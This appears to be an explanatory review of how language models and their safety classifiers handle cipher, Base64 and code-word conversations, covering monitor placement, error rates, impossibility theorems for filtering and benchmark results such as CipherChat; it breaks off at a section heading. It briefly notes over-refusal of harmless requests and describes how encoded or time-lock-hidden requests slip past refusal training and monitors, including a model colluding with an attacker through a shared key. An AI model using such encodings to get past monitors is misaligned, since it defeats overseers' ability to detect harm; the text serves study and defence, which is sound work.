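# Encoded conversations and AI safety classifiers: whether models stay safe in cipher, and how harm is detected across a conversation

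## What encoded conversations are and what safety systems check

An encoded conversation is a dialogue between a person and a language model in which one or both sides write in a cipher, an encoding or an agreed code instead of ordinary language. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text that includes ciphers, puzzles and encoded data, so many models can read and write some of these forms without special preparation. Most encoded conversations are harmless. People play with puzzles, and programmers routinely paste in encoded data. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests and also run software that checks messages for dangerous content, but either safeguard may fail to detect danger in a coded message, which can look like gibberish or small talk. Research on this problem usually starts from CipherChat, a 2023 study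 of whether models keep to their safety training when the chat is in cipher.

### Kinds of encoding

A cipher transforms the letters of a message by a rule. One of the oldest ciphers moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, "see you at lunch" becomes "vhh brx dw oxqfk". Anyone who knows the shift can undo it, and anyone who doesn't can try all twenty-five shifts in a few minutes. But without decoding, a list of banned words would match nothing, and a classifier trained to detect danger in ordinary sentences would find no familiar patterns. Word lengths and the doubled letter survive the shift, which helps codebreakers, but they carry no meaning on their own. Decoding recovers the whole message, so safety depends heavily on whether the model, the monitor, or both decode it.

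Standard encodings involve no secret. The best known is Base64, which *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) specifies for internet use. It takes data 24 bits at a time and writes each group as four characters from a fixed alphabet of 64, so that any file can pass through systems that accept only plain text. The result looks scrambled, but Josefsson warns that the encoding only visually hides information such as passwords and provides no "computational confidentiality". He mentions security incidents in which a user shared a record of network traffic without realising that the password was still in it. A monitor that recognises the format can decode the text automatically.

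Other methods hide a message inside text that looks ordinary. This is a form of steganography, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as communicating "in a way that hides the existence of the communication". Text in cipher is visibly a coded message, whereas a steganographic text passes for something like a recipe or a holiday letter, and only someone who has the right rule knows which parts to read.

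Agreed code words give ordinary words a secret meaning. If two people planning a surprise party agree that "umbrella" means the birthday cake, "I'll bring the umbrella at six" is still a natural English sentence. Decoding its letters won't turn "umbrella" into "cake", because the link exists only in the message where they agreed on it. Someone who missed that message has to guess from context.

The boundaries between these methods are loose. Cryptographers separate codes from ciphers more strictly than most AI papers do, users can stack one method on another, and code words arguably count as steganography under NIST's definition. For a monitor, these labels matter less than whether the text looks strange and whether it can be decoded without something the parties exchanged earlier that the monitor doesn't have. Ciphertext and Base64 look strange, so a monitor could treat strangeness as a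 warning sign, but it would also flag some programmers who send encoded data for innocent reasons.

### Refusal training and classifiers

Developers guard against harmful use both within the model and outside it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists refusal techniques and the monitoring of inputs and outputs as distinct safeguards in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). *RISA* (2026) distinguishes training, which changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), from external guardrails, which leave the model unchanged and act before or after it generates a reply.

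Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers adjust the model's parameters until its replies resemble those in example conversations. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a version that pairs each harmful query with a refusal, includes benign requests in the same training, and balances the two with a coefficient between 0 and 1. In another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several replies, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers train the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) attributes refusal behaviour to these procedures and notes that a small set of harmful examples in later fine-tuning is enough to remove it. A third method replaces the human rankings with a fixed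 rule that checks whether a reply is harmful.

Safety training gives the model examples to generalise from, not a list of forbidden topics. The model sometimes generalises too far and refuses harmless questions that resemble harmful ones (over-refusal), and sometimes does not generalise far enough. Encoded requests are an obvious candidate for the second problem, through what is called mismatched generalization, where a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover.

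It is still unclear how robust refusal is, even without ciphers. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters in three different ways and examined how refusal worked inside them. They wanted refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, doesn't reduce general ability, and can be corrected by developers with small edits. None of the training methods achieved all three goals, and they caution against treating current methods as a solved defence.

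The second safeguard is a classifier, a separate model that takes in text and returns a verdict or a score for how harmful the text appears. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built an early and influential one at Meta, *Llama Guard*, by fine-tuning a language model to sort text into risk categories, with judging prompts and judging responses as two distinct tasks. A classifier that judges one message at a time is called a per-turn classifier. When a classifier flags a message, the system can block it, ask for a safer rewrite, or pass the case to a slower and better classifier.

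The two safeguards are different systems with different training, so an encoded exchange (a request and its reply in code) can get past either, both or neither. The model might decode a harmful request and decline it, just as it would in English, so no harm results if a classifier misses it. If the model would answer, a classifier might still block the request or the reply. If the model answers and no classifier flags anything, the harmful reply reaches the user.

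The model may also decode the message incorrectly and reply with nonsense. This matters when interpreting experiments, because the output is harmless even though the model didn't refuse. Even a model that decodes correctly often gives less accurate answers when it has to work in an encoded form.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish two causes of a classifier's miss in *Unread or Unenforced?*. In some cases, the harmful content never appears in the classifier's internal activations, so the classifier judges the message without having decoded it. In others, the content is there, but the classifier still passes the message as safe. More training on verdicts should help in the second case but won't in the first, because the network contains nothing for a better decision rule to act on. Zhang and colleagues add that they measured only the classifier, so their results are no evidence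 about whether the model behind it would refuse, comply or fail to decode the message.

### What a monitor judges

A developer also has to decide how much text a monitor checks at once. The smallest option is the input, the user's message before the model replies. A monitor placed there can stop a harmful request before the model does anything, but it will also block requests that the model would have handled safely, because it can't check the model's response. If the request is in cipher, the monitor has only the encoded text to check.

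An output monitor checks the model's response. If the user writes in cipher and the model answers in plain English, this monitor receives readable text even though the input monitor did not. But Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* that checking responses delays their display to the user and cannot undo an action the model took before the check, such as a call to an outside tool.

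Hu and colleagues, from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, compared these placements on 1,250 single-turn English conversations, for which annotators wrote the prompts and labelled the results, and on 5,654 public prompts. They counted how often the user received a safe and relevant answer, and how often a harmful one. Among the set-ups that simply block what they flag, checking only the response gave users the most safe and relevant answers in both settings. Checking input and response together let fewer harmful answers through. The researchers attribute the first result to the model's refusal training, which already dealt with many of the inputs that an input filter would have blocked. That's a reasonable argument for output checks in ordinary chat, but it depends on refusal training working, which is in doubt when the chat is in code.

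Output checks also have trouble with some encoded replies. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on the AI developer Anthropic's safeguards, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that a monitor can interpret some disguised outputs, such as Base64, without the input, but not others. For example, a monitor that sees only the reply "Keep the umbrella in the fridge until six" can't tell that it is about a cake if "umbrella" was defined as "cake" in the request.

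An exchange classifier therefore judges the reply together with the input that prompted it. Anthropic explains in its plain-language account of the same system that separate checks on input and output are weak against techniques that link the two. But an exchange classifier that receives only the latest request and reply will miss a code the parties agreed on ten messages earlier. Exchange classifiers may differ in how far back they look. The one Cunningham and colleagues describe evaluates each reply in the context of the full conversation.

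Conversation-level detection judges harm from several turns or from the whole conversation, and the arguments for it also apply outside ciphers. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), which studies messages between people on a gaming platform, notes that the same message can be innocent or part of grooming depending on its context. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), which studies AI image stories, argues that judging one prompt or one picture is not enough when a user spreads hateful intent over a sequence of requests. It recommends that providers keep the user's inputs in order and assess their accumulated meaning before generating anything new.

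Some designs detect harm across a conversation by keeping a running record instead of rereading everything. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tracks signals such as how far the topic has drifted, what has been disclosed so far and whether the model's refusals are weakening. It scores detectors partly on how soon they raise the alarm.

Only a provider that keeps the session history can use longer context to monitor a conversation while it is still going on. Language models also tend to make poor use of information in the middle of a long text. The Roblox study split its chat logs into 38,856 conversations of fifty lines each, partly to limit that effect and partly to keep them short enough for people to review. Any such split could separate a code word from the message that defined it.

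Developers can also train a small classifier, called an activation probe, on a model's internal activations rather than on text. These activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a message. If the model has decoded a cipher internally, a probe might in principle detect the decoded meaning even where the text doesn't show it.

### Thresholds and error rates

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to decide what score is high enough to act on. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter. If the filter scores one email at 0.51 and another at 0.99, a threshold of 0.5 flags both as spam, while a threshold of 0.95 flags only the second.

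The true positive rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. The example below applies an invented classifier to 10 harmful messages and 1,000 harmless ones at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful messages flagged (of 10) | Harmless messages flagged (of 1,000) | True positive rate | False positive rate |
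|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 10 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1 | 30% | 0.1% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful messages through. At 0.5, the classifier flags 109 messages, and only 9 of them are harmful. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of these messages while catching none of the harmful ones. Google makes the same point about rare categories in general.

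In real traffic, harm is probably much rarer than 1 in 100, so developers aim for very low false positive rates. Suppose 100 messages in a million are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 of them with a false positive rate of 0.1% will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the classifiers they compared so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic over a month, so its false positive rate was at most about 0.05%, and lower if some of the flagged requests were harmful. A first-stage classifier that only escalates suspicious cases can raise many more false alarms, because the user never notices them.

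A false positive rate per message cannot be compared directly with a rate per conversation. If a per-turn classifier has a false positive rate of 1% and its errors are independent, it has an 18% chance of raising at least one false alarm over a harmless conversation of twenty messages (1 − 0.99²⁰). Real errors are not independent, since a nurse asking about overdoses may set off the same classifier repeatedly, so the true figure could be quite different.

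A classifier that flagged everything in an unusual format would catch every encoded attack, but it would also flag every harmless encoded message. Zhang and colleagues therefore run each classifier on harmless prompts in the same encoding as the harmful ones. They also run it on both sets in plain English, with a hundred harmful prompts and a hundred harmless ones on matching topics. In plain English, the two classifiers they tested already differed by 22 percentage points in how many of the harmless prompts they blocked. Without that baseline, anyone comparing the two on encoded prompts would attribute this existing difference to the cipher.

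## Theoretical arguments about safety training and filters

Error rates describe only the messages tested. A few researchers have tried to explain more generally why safeguards fail on coded text, and whether a safeguard that never fails could exist. Depending on the explanation, the safeguard lacks examples to learn from, the key to the code, or time to decode the message. The difference matters in practice because adding training examples will not give a safeguard a key it lacks.

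### Mismatched generalization and safety-capability parity

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe mismatched generalization, in which a model understands a coded request and answers it without safety considerations. They trace this failure to differences between two stages of training. Developers first pretrain the model to predict text from an enormous and varied collection, then give it safety training on a smaller and narrower set of examples. The model therefore learns many abilities in pretraining that safety training doesn't cover, including how to read encoded text.

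They distinguish mismatched generalization from a failure they call competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and some requests make those two goals conflict. More safety examples might close a gap in what the training covers, but they wouldn't remove a conflict between its goals. A coded request can involve both problems, because it often comes with instructions about how to decode it and how to reply. A harmful reply in cipher therefore doesn't prove mismatched generalization by itself.

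The best evidence in the paper is a comparison of two OpenAI models from 2023. The smaller one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, could not follow instructions in a standard encoding. GPT-4 could, but with fewer safeguards. The weaker model was safer on these requests only because it didn't understand them. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger won't solve the problem and may make it worse. Each new model may be able to read forms of text that the previous one couldn't, and safety training has to cover all of them and their combinations.

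This explanation fits the results, but the researchers could not check it directly because they had no access to the safety training data for GPT-4 or Claude. They say only that the data probably contained no encoded instructions. A result for Claude v1.3 also supports the explanation. That model refused nearly all harmful role play, which Anthropic had apparently trained it to do, and it even refused a harmless request in the same style, but other kinds of harmful request still succeeded. The training seems to have worked on role play, while making the model slightly overcautious, but not to have generalized much to other requests.

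The argument does not imply that the gap is permanent. Developers can add encoded requests to safety training. A model might also refuse a coded request unlike any in its safety training, if decoding the request produces much the same internal activations as reading it in English. Only experiments can show how often this happens, and the rate may change between model generations.

Based on their results, Wei and colleagues also propose "safety-capability parity", the principle that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Otherwise, the model will be able to interpret some harmful requests that the filter cannot. They expect similar trouble for human labelers, who may struggle to judge disguised text without assistance.

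The proposal mainly concerns separate classifiers. A model can in principle use everything it can decode when deciding whether to refuse, but a classifier is usually much smaller than the model it monitors, to save money and time.

It is less clear what "as sophisticated" should mean. A small classifier with a Base64 decoder can handle Base64 as well as the largest model. But Wei and colleagues note that new abilities appear unpredictably, and a developer can't write a decoder for a format that nobody knows the model can read. Parity also might not be enough, and Wei and colleagues say only that it may be necessary. Zhang and colleagues described classifiers that passed a message even though its harmful content was present in their internal activations, and a more capable classifier could make the same mistake.

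### Why a reply alone can't show whether it is safe

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), revised as *Position* (2024), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued that no improvement in a filter's ability to interpret text would help if it must decide from the model's reply alone whether the reply's meaning is acceptable. They call this kind of filtering semantic output censorship, in contrast to syntactic censorship, which checks only the form of a text, such as whether it contains a banned word.

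To state the theorem, let Σⁿ be the set of all texts up to some maximum length *n*, and let *P* be the set of texts that the provider permits. The filter passes a reply *x* if *x* is in *P* and otherwise replaces it with something harmless, such as a refusal. Let *g* be an invertible transformation, such as a cipher, meaning a rule that turns every text into a text from which another rule, *g*⁻¹, can always recover the original.

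Glukhov and colleagues then require the filter to be invariant, meaning that if *x* is not in *P* and the user knows *g*⁻¹, then *g*(*x*) must not be in *P* either. This is reasonable, since dangerous instructions are just as dangerous in cipher if the user has the key. They also assume that a user can give the model instructions for any such *g* and that the model will output *g*(*x*), where *x* is the answer it would have given in plain form.

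Under these conditions, if the user may know a *g*⁻¹ that the filter lacks, then by the theorem *P* = ∅ or *P* = Σⁿ, which means the filter must block every possible reply or none.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a filter protects a surprise party. It forbids "The party is on Friday" and permits "The library shuts at nine". An invertible transformation swaps these two sentences and leaves every other text unchanged. By the assumption about the model, a user could have asked it to apply this swap. In that case, the output "The library shuts at nine" would tell the user about the party, so invariance requires the filter to block it. The filter cannot distinguish this case from one without a swap, because the text is identical. To enforce its rule reliably, it must always block the library sentence, which contradicts the premise that the sentence is permitted.

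The same reasoning applies to any permitted sentence, because some transformation turns the forbidden sentence into it. So if the filter forbids even one text, it can't safely permit any other. Glukhov and colleagues use the same logic in their proof, but with sets of texts of equal size instead of single sentences.

The problem arises because the harm in a reply depends on both the text and what the reader knows, and the filter has only the text. The library sentence contains no trace of the party, so even a more capable filter could not detect it. This result differs from the problem that Wei and colleagues raised, where a filter that was better at decoding would do better.

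The weakest step in the argument is that the filter must block the library sentence because it may be a disguise, however unlikely that is. Almost every message about library hours really is about library hours, so a filter that accepts a small risk of error can let them all through. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't estimate how often a good filter would be wrong. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that they studied worst cases, and that the AI safety community hasn't settled whether it wants guarantees or only good results in tests.

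A real user also wouldn't ask for the transformation in the proof. To specify a swap between a harmless text and a forbidden one, the user must already have the forbidden text, and most people who ask for dangerous information don't. Glukhov and colleagues say that a real attacker would need a transformation that doesn't require knowing the answer in advance. An ordinary cipher meets this requirement, but its output usually looks strange enough for a filter to notice.

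One way to get a guarantee is to permit only replies from a list that the provider has approved in advance. Very strict versions would attract few paying users because, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, they reduce the model to a large lookup table.

The theorem covers only replies. For requests, Glukhov and colleagues offer a separate argument based on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. Rice's theorem states that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A request can contain instructions that amount to a program, including instructions for decoding another part of the request, so no filter can determine in every case what such a request will lead to.

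Rice's theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not technically apply to real systems, where requests and memory are finite. A filter could carry out the instructions in a request and check the output. That might take as much computing as the model itself uses, and providers usually want filters to use much less.

### Filters that are much faster than the model

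Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that can't do as much computing as the model. They published a revised version at the ICLR conference as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). Their results depend on time-lock puzzles, which their maker can produce quickly but which take everyone else a set amount of computing time to solve. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced these puzzles in 1996 as a way to keep a message unreadable until a later time.

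In the original design, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers *p* and *q* to get *n*, and picks a starting number *r* and a number of steps *t*. The solution is the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square *r*, take the remainder, square that, and so on *t* times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so adding computers doesn't speed up the calculation. The maker can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

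With *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, taking the remainder on division by 77 each time, to get 16. The maker finds that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 60, and so gets 2⁴ = 16 at once. Because 77 is easy to factor, real puzzles use far larger numbers. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut, but cryptographers assume it based on decades of experience.

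The main theorem concerns filters that check the user's prompt. Take any language model *M* that spends computing time of about *t* on each token (a word or piece of a word), and any source *G* of harmless prompts that is varied enough. Ball and colleagues prove that there is another source of prompts, *G*′, and a modified model, *M*′, for which three things hold:

- *M*′ responds to a prompt from *G*′ almost exactly as *M* would respond to a harmful request written openly.
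- *M*′ behaves just like *M* on nearly all prompts from *G*.
- No filter that runs in time well below *t*^ε, where ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1, can tell prompts from *G*′ and *G* apart much better than by guessing.

The third statement holds only if time-lock puzzles are secure. Ball and colleagues also assume in the later version that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. They require the filter to accept most prompts from *G*, since a filter that rejected everything would succeed trivially.

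The proof relies on a program that writes realistic prompts, using random numbers to choose its words. *G*′ is the same program as *G*, but it replaces the random numbers with a puzzle that contains a locked harmful request. Ball and colleagues show that anyone without the time to solve such a puzzle can't tell it from random numbers, so the resulting prompts look like ordinary ones. They define *M*′ as a model that has the time, solves the puzzle and answers the request. A fast filter that could separate the two kinds of prompt would also be a fast test for telling a puzzle from random numbers, which the security assumption rules out. The harmless prompts have to be varied because a source with only ten possible prompts would have too few to hide a puzzle in.

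Unlike the result of Glukhov and colleagues, where the user has a key that the filter lacks, this argument needs no shared secret. Anyone who spends the required time can solve the puzzle, and the fast filter fails only because it has to decide before then.

No developer sets out to build a model like *M*′, which searches its prompts for hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues call its behaviour contrived. They argue that one counterexample is still enough, because an outside party who filters a model without access to its internals needs a method that works whatever the model is like. They also point out that weaknesses cryptographers once thought artificial have led to real thefts, including one of over $60 million from an Ethereum project in 2016. These arguments are a good reason not to promise that a filter is complete, but the theorem is weak evidence about any particular chatbot because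 it doesn't show that ordinary models behave like *M*′.

The theorem also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. If ε were ½ and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take far fewer than a million. A classifier with a hundredth of the model's parameters reduces compute only by a constant factor, which isn't enough for the theorem to apply. Ball and colleagues cite Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, as an example of a filter much smaller than the models it might guard. This shows that providers use smaller models as filters, but not that the difference in compute is as large as the theorem requires. The gap could be wider in practice when a model reasons at length before it answers and the filter reads the prompt only once.

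Ball and colleagues also give stronger versions of their argument for models that cooperate with the attacker. If the model and the user share a secret key, or the model has a published key for receiving encrypted messages, even a much slower filter will fail. These versions would matter if someone had tampered with the model or if it were working against its developer, but they have little to do with an ordinary user who talks to an ordinary chatbot in cipher.

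Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter that checks the model's reply can fail, even if it sees the prompt too and uses more computing time than the model. The proof assumes a different measure of harm, based on what eventually happens in the world once someone acts on the reply. Neither the model nor the filter can consult this measure, which may take far longer to compute than either of them runs. In the proof, the reply contains a harmful message hidden behind a puzzle that the filter doesn't have time to solve. The measure counts the reply as harmful because the puzzle will eventually be solved.

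So the filter on replies fails when it has less computing power than whoever uses the reply. That condition may not hold when the provider has a data centre and the user has a laptop. It is more plausible for harm that nobody can compute in advance, such as the long-term effects of a complicated business plan, which is closer to the example Ball and colleagues give. Encoded chat fits the argument less well, because the user has to decode the reply soon for it to be useful.

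Ball and colleagues conclude that the resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability. Their conclusion resembles the parity that Wei and colleagues proposed, but it is based on a proof instead of observed failures. The proof is only about computing time when a filter checks a message. It doesn't apply to how a company should divide its research budget, and it doesn't show that a filter with equal computing time would succeed.

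### What the theorems leave open

The theorem of Glukhov and colleagues does not apply to a filter that sees the request along with the reply, as they acknowledge. A model needs instructions to use an unfamiliar code, and a filter that receives everything the model received has those instructions too, which are often enough to decode the reply. This is a theoretical reason to prefer an exchange classifier to one that checks replies alone. The advantage depends on how far back the filter looks, and it disappears when a user collects harmless-looking pieces in separate conversations or accounts and combines them elsewhere, a problem that Glukhov and colleagues treat separately. The filter may also not have enough time to decode the reply, a limit that Ball and colleagues describe.

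The theorem on prompts doesn't cover a monitor with as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues set this case aside for two reasons. If the provider had a trustworthy filter that strong, it could use the filter's technology in place of the model. And if the filter is as powerful as the model, somebody has to make sure that the filter is safe too. The second point is fair, but a monitor that only returns a verdict has fewer ways to do damage than a model that writes whole answers. Computing demand is probably the more serious obstacle, since a monitor of equal size could roughly double the computing needed for each conversation.

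Many providers would try to save money by sending only suspicious messages to the expensive monitor. The theorem suggests that this plan can fail. If the cheap first filter can't distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones, it won't flag them, and they will never reach the stronger monitor. Sending some messages on at random would avoid this problem, because the selection wouldn't depend on what the first filter can detect. The plan may still work well for ordinary ciphers, because the text looks strange enough for the first filter to flag it.

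These theorems all treat the model as a closed box, so they don't cover monitors that read its activations. An activation probe could use whatever the model has decoded, so it might not need a cipher's key or time to solve a puzzle. Ball and colleagues similarly conclude that effective filtering requires access to the model's internals. Glukhov and colleagues are more cautious and doubt that anyone could guarantee such a detector's reliability. *Position* describes internal signals as at best stand-ins for what a text means, with errors that an attacker might exploit.

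*NeuroFilter* (2026) reports a small test in the setting that Glukhov and colleagues describe. The model had to encode its replies in a simple cipher, so a filter on the reply text would have failed. Probes on the model still detected malicious prompts accurately before it answered, though with slightly less confidence than without the cipher. The probes judged the request, which was not encoded, so the test doesn't show how well probes work when the request is encoded too.

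Review after the fact removes the time limit. Anyone who does the required computation can open a time-lock puzzle, so a provider could open one while reviewing stored conversations overnight. The provider wouldn't know which ones to open, because the dangerous prompts look harmless, but it could check a random sample. If it thoroughly reviewed 1% of requests, a user who sent 100 hidden ones would have about a 63% chance of having at least one reviewed (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). By then the user has the answers, so review can lead to a banned account or a better filter but can't undo the harm. Extra time also doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the key. A reviewer who has only the replies is in the same position as the filter in the theorem of Glukhov and colleagues, so providers need to keep whole conversations for this to work.

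Glukhov and colleagues also recommended that developers treat this as a computer security problem and use standard tools such as monitoring users and controlling their access. These measures don't require deciding what every text means. If the provider limits which tools and data a model can use for an unknown user, a coded request can do less damage even when no filter can decode it.

The model's mistakes also limit attackers. The theorem about replies assumes that the model carries out any transformation perfectly, but Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that language models often made arithmetic mistakes. If a model got each letter right 99% of the time, a reply of 500 letters would contain about five wrong ones. A reader can usually repair five wrong letters in a story, but a single wrong digit in a measurement may go unnoticed and make the answer useless. This loss of accuracy is not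 a dependable defence because it shrinks as models improve. Glukhov and colleagues expected that a model that can run code could meet their assumption, since the code would do the transformation exactly.

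## Tests of whether models stay safe in encoded dialogue

### CipherChat

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues introduced CipherChat to test whether safety training conducted mainly in natural language still works when both sides of a conversation write in cipher. Their paper, *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, appeared in August 2023 and at the machine learning conference ICLR the following year. Mismatched generalization would predict that the training fails in cipher, provided the model can read it.

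The researchers took their questions from an existing Chinese safety benchmark, drawing 199 at random from each of 11 chosen domains, including crime, privacy, insults and mental health. They translated the questions into English with Google's translation service and corrected the results by hand. They mainly tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. For each language they tried four ciphers or standard encodings, and they used a simple program to decode the models' replies.

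Yuan and colleagues measured whether replies were valid and whether they were safe. A reply was valid if it was natural and relevant to the question, and human annotators judged this for 50 replies per setting, all from the crime domain. GPT-4 was used to judge safety. The unsafe rate is the share of unsafe replies among all replies, including those that made no sense. In the crime domain, GPT-4's judgments matched people's 96.3% of the time on average. Because its instructions were different for each domain, it may have been more or less accurate in the other ten.

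GPT-4 gave valid replies 86% to 100% of the time in five of the eight combinations of language and encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was never above 72%, and it was 6% or less in five of the eight. Both models had an unsafe rate of 0% on crime questions in plain language, but GPT-4's rate ranged from 10.7% to 73.4% when the same questions were in encodings it could use. Yuan and colleagues also averaged the unsafe rate over all 11 domains, using the encoding with the highest rate in each language. The average for GPT-4 was 72.1% in English and 45.2% in Chinese, compared with 23.7% and 17.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a few domains, including insults and mental health, nearly all replies were unsafe.

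Yuan and colleagues concluded that more powerful models give less safe replies in cipher. That conclusion depends on whether unsafe replies are counted as a share of all replies or only of valid ones. Both models could hold a conversation in only three of the eight settings. For those three, the table gives each model's unsafe rate on crime questions, first as reported and then divided by the share of replies that were valid.

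| Setting | GPT-3.5 Turbo, of all replies | GPT-4, of all replies | GPT-3.5 Turbo, of valid replies | GPT-4, of valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37% | 68% | 78% | 68% |
| Chinese, one encoding | 39% | 46% | 75% | 47% |
| Chinese, another encoding | 27% | 11% | 37% | 11% |

GPT-4 had a higher rate of unsafe replies than GPT-3.5 Turbo in two of the three settings when measured as a share of all replies. When measured as a share of valid replies, GPT-3.5 Turbo appears to have had the higher rate in all three. The second calculation is rough, because each validity figure comes from only 50 replies and a reply could be unsafe without being valid. But it suggests that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, was no better at refusing and just produced nonsense more often. GPT-4 was still the greater risk overall, since it could use more of the encodings.

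Yuan and colleagues' briefer test of Claude 2 shows that a model can read a code and still reply safely in it. In one encoding, Claude 2 gave valid replies to 96% of the English crime questions, and none of those replies were unsafe. The test was small, and Claude 2 could not use the other cipher they tried. The open Llama 2 and Falcon models in the same comparison could hardly use either.

CipherChat also can't show how much of the effect came from the encoding. The test messages contained other material besides the encoded question, and the unsafe rate changed a great deal when the researchers varied that material. In one condition without encoding, GPT-4 still gave unsafe replies to 70.9% of the English crime questions. The results are good evidence that GPT-4's safety training could fail in an encoded exchange, but they measure the combined effect of the encoding and the other material.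 A user who typed only an encoded question might have got a different answer.

### Refusing a request and withholding harmful text

*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) splits a model's safety in cipher into two abilities. The first is refusing a harmful request that arrives in cipher, which the paper calls the safety of instruction refusal. The second is avoiding writing harmful text when the request gives no sign of harm, which it calls generation safety. A model could be good at only one of these.

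To measure both, they asked models only to decrypt texts, not to answer them. Each encrypted text has one correct decryption, so the researchers could compare the output with the original without asking a judge whether it was harmful. They used 78 harmless texts, 100 harmful instructions and 100 harmful replies, and encrypted each in nine ways, which made 2,502 samples. For each model they then calculated:

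- instruction refusal = decryption score on harmless texts − decryption score on harmful instructions
- generation safety = decryption score on harmless texts − decryption score on harmful replies

A large positive difference suggests that the model can decrypt harmful text but is withholding the result. The main score is exact match, the share of texts that the model decrypted perfectly. A second score, BLEU, gives partial credit for overlapping words and phrases.

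The five models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large. None handled the harder ciphers well, so Maskey and colleagues based the safety analysis on the four easiest methods. Every model also failed on one of those four, which lowers all the averages.

Claude decrypted 71% of the harmless texts exactly, 46% of the harmful instructions and 51% of the harmful replies. GPT-4o decrypted 48%, 42% and 47%, so its rate for harmful replies was almost the same as for harmless texts. GPT-4o mini decrypted 36%, 19% and 18%. Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro decrypted harmful and harmless texts at nearly the same rates, but we can't infer their willingness from this because they decrypted only 6% and 1% of the harmless texts.

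Part of Claude's drop probably came from small errors rather than refusals. With one of the ciphers, its exact matches fell from 90% on harmless texts to 58% on harmful instructions, while its BLEU score fell only from 0.98 to 0.89. A refusal would share few words with the original, so in most of these cases Claude must have decrypted nearly everything correctly. Maskey and colleagues infer that safety training suppresses exact copies of harmful text more than partial ones. But ordinary decoding mistakes would produce much the same scores, especially if the harmful texts were harder to decrypt for another reason, such as their wording.

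It is debatable whether a drop on harmful instructions is good. Maskey and colleagues treat it as over-refusal, since decrypting a harmful question produces only the question. A moderator who found a coded message would have good reason to ask what it said. The researchers do want a drop on harmful replies, but they acknowledge that the replies in their data were short openings with little of the dangerous content that would follow. Anyone who can encrypt a harmful reply also already has the text, so the test shows whether a model will reproduce harmful text, which is easier to measure than whether it would write something new and dangerous. The researchers rely on earlier work, including CipherChat, for evidence on whether models answer harmful requests in cipher.

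Maskey and colleagues also compared six defences on GPT-4o. Three act before the model processes the text. A perplexity filter rejects statistically unusual text, re-tokenization splits the text into smaller pieces, and Llama Guard checks the input. They class the other three as acting after the model. Self-Reminder changes the prompt to encourage safer replies, Self-Examination has the model check its own reply, and Llama Guard checks the reply. The table gives the share of texts that GPT-4o decrypted exactly under each defence.

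| Defence | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Perplexity filter | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| Re-tokenization | 32% | 23% | 48% |
| Llama Guard on the input | 48% | 41% | 48% |
| Self-Reminder | 48% | 41% | 48% |
| Self-Examination | 48% | 6% | 2% |
| Llama Guard on the reply | 49% | 5% | 12% |

The perplexity filter blocked strange-looking text whether or not it was harmful. Llama Guard made almost no difference when it checked only the encrypted input, but it stopped most of the harmful text, without affecting harmless texts, once it could check the decrypted reply. Maskey and colleagues still criticise the two successful defences for blocking the decryption of harmful questions, because they think a model should allow it.

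The models in this test replied in plain English because their task was decryption. The models in CipherChat usually replied in cipher, so this test's result may not carry over to conversations in which both sides use cipher.

### When a failure to decode looks like a refusal

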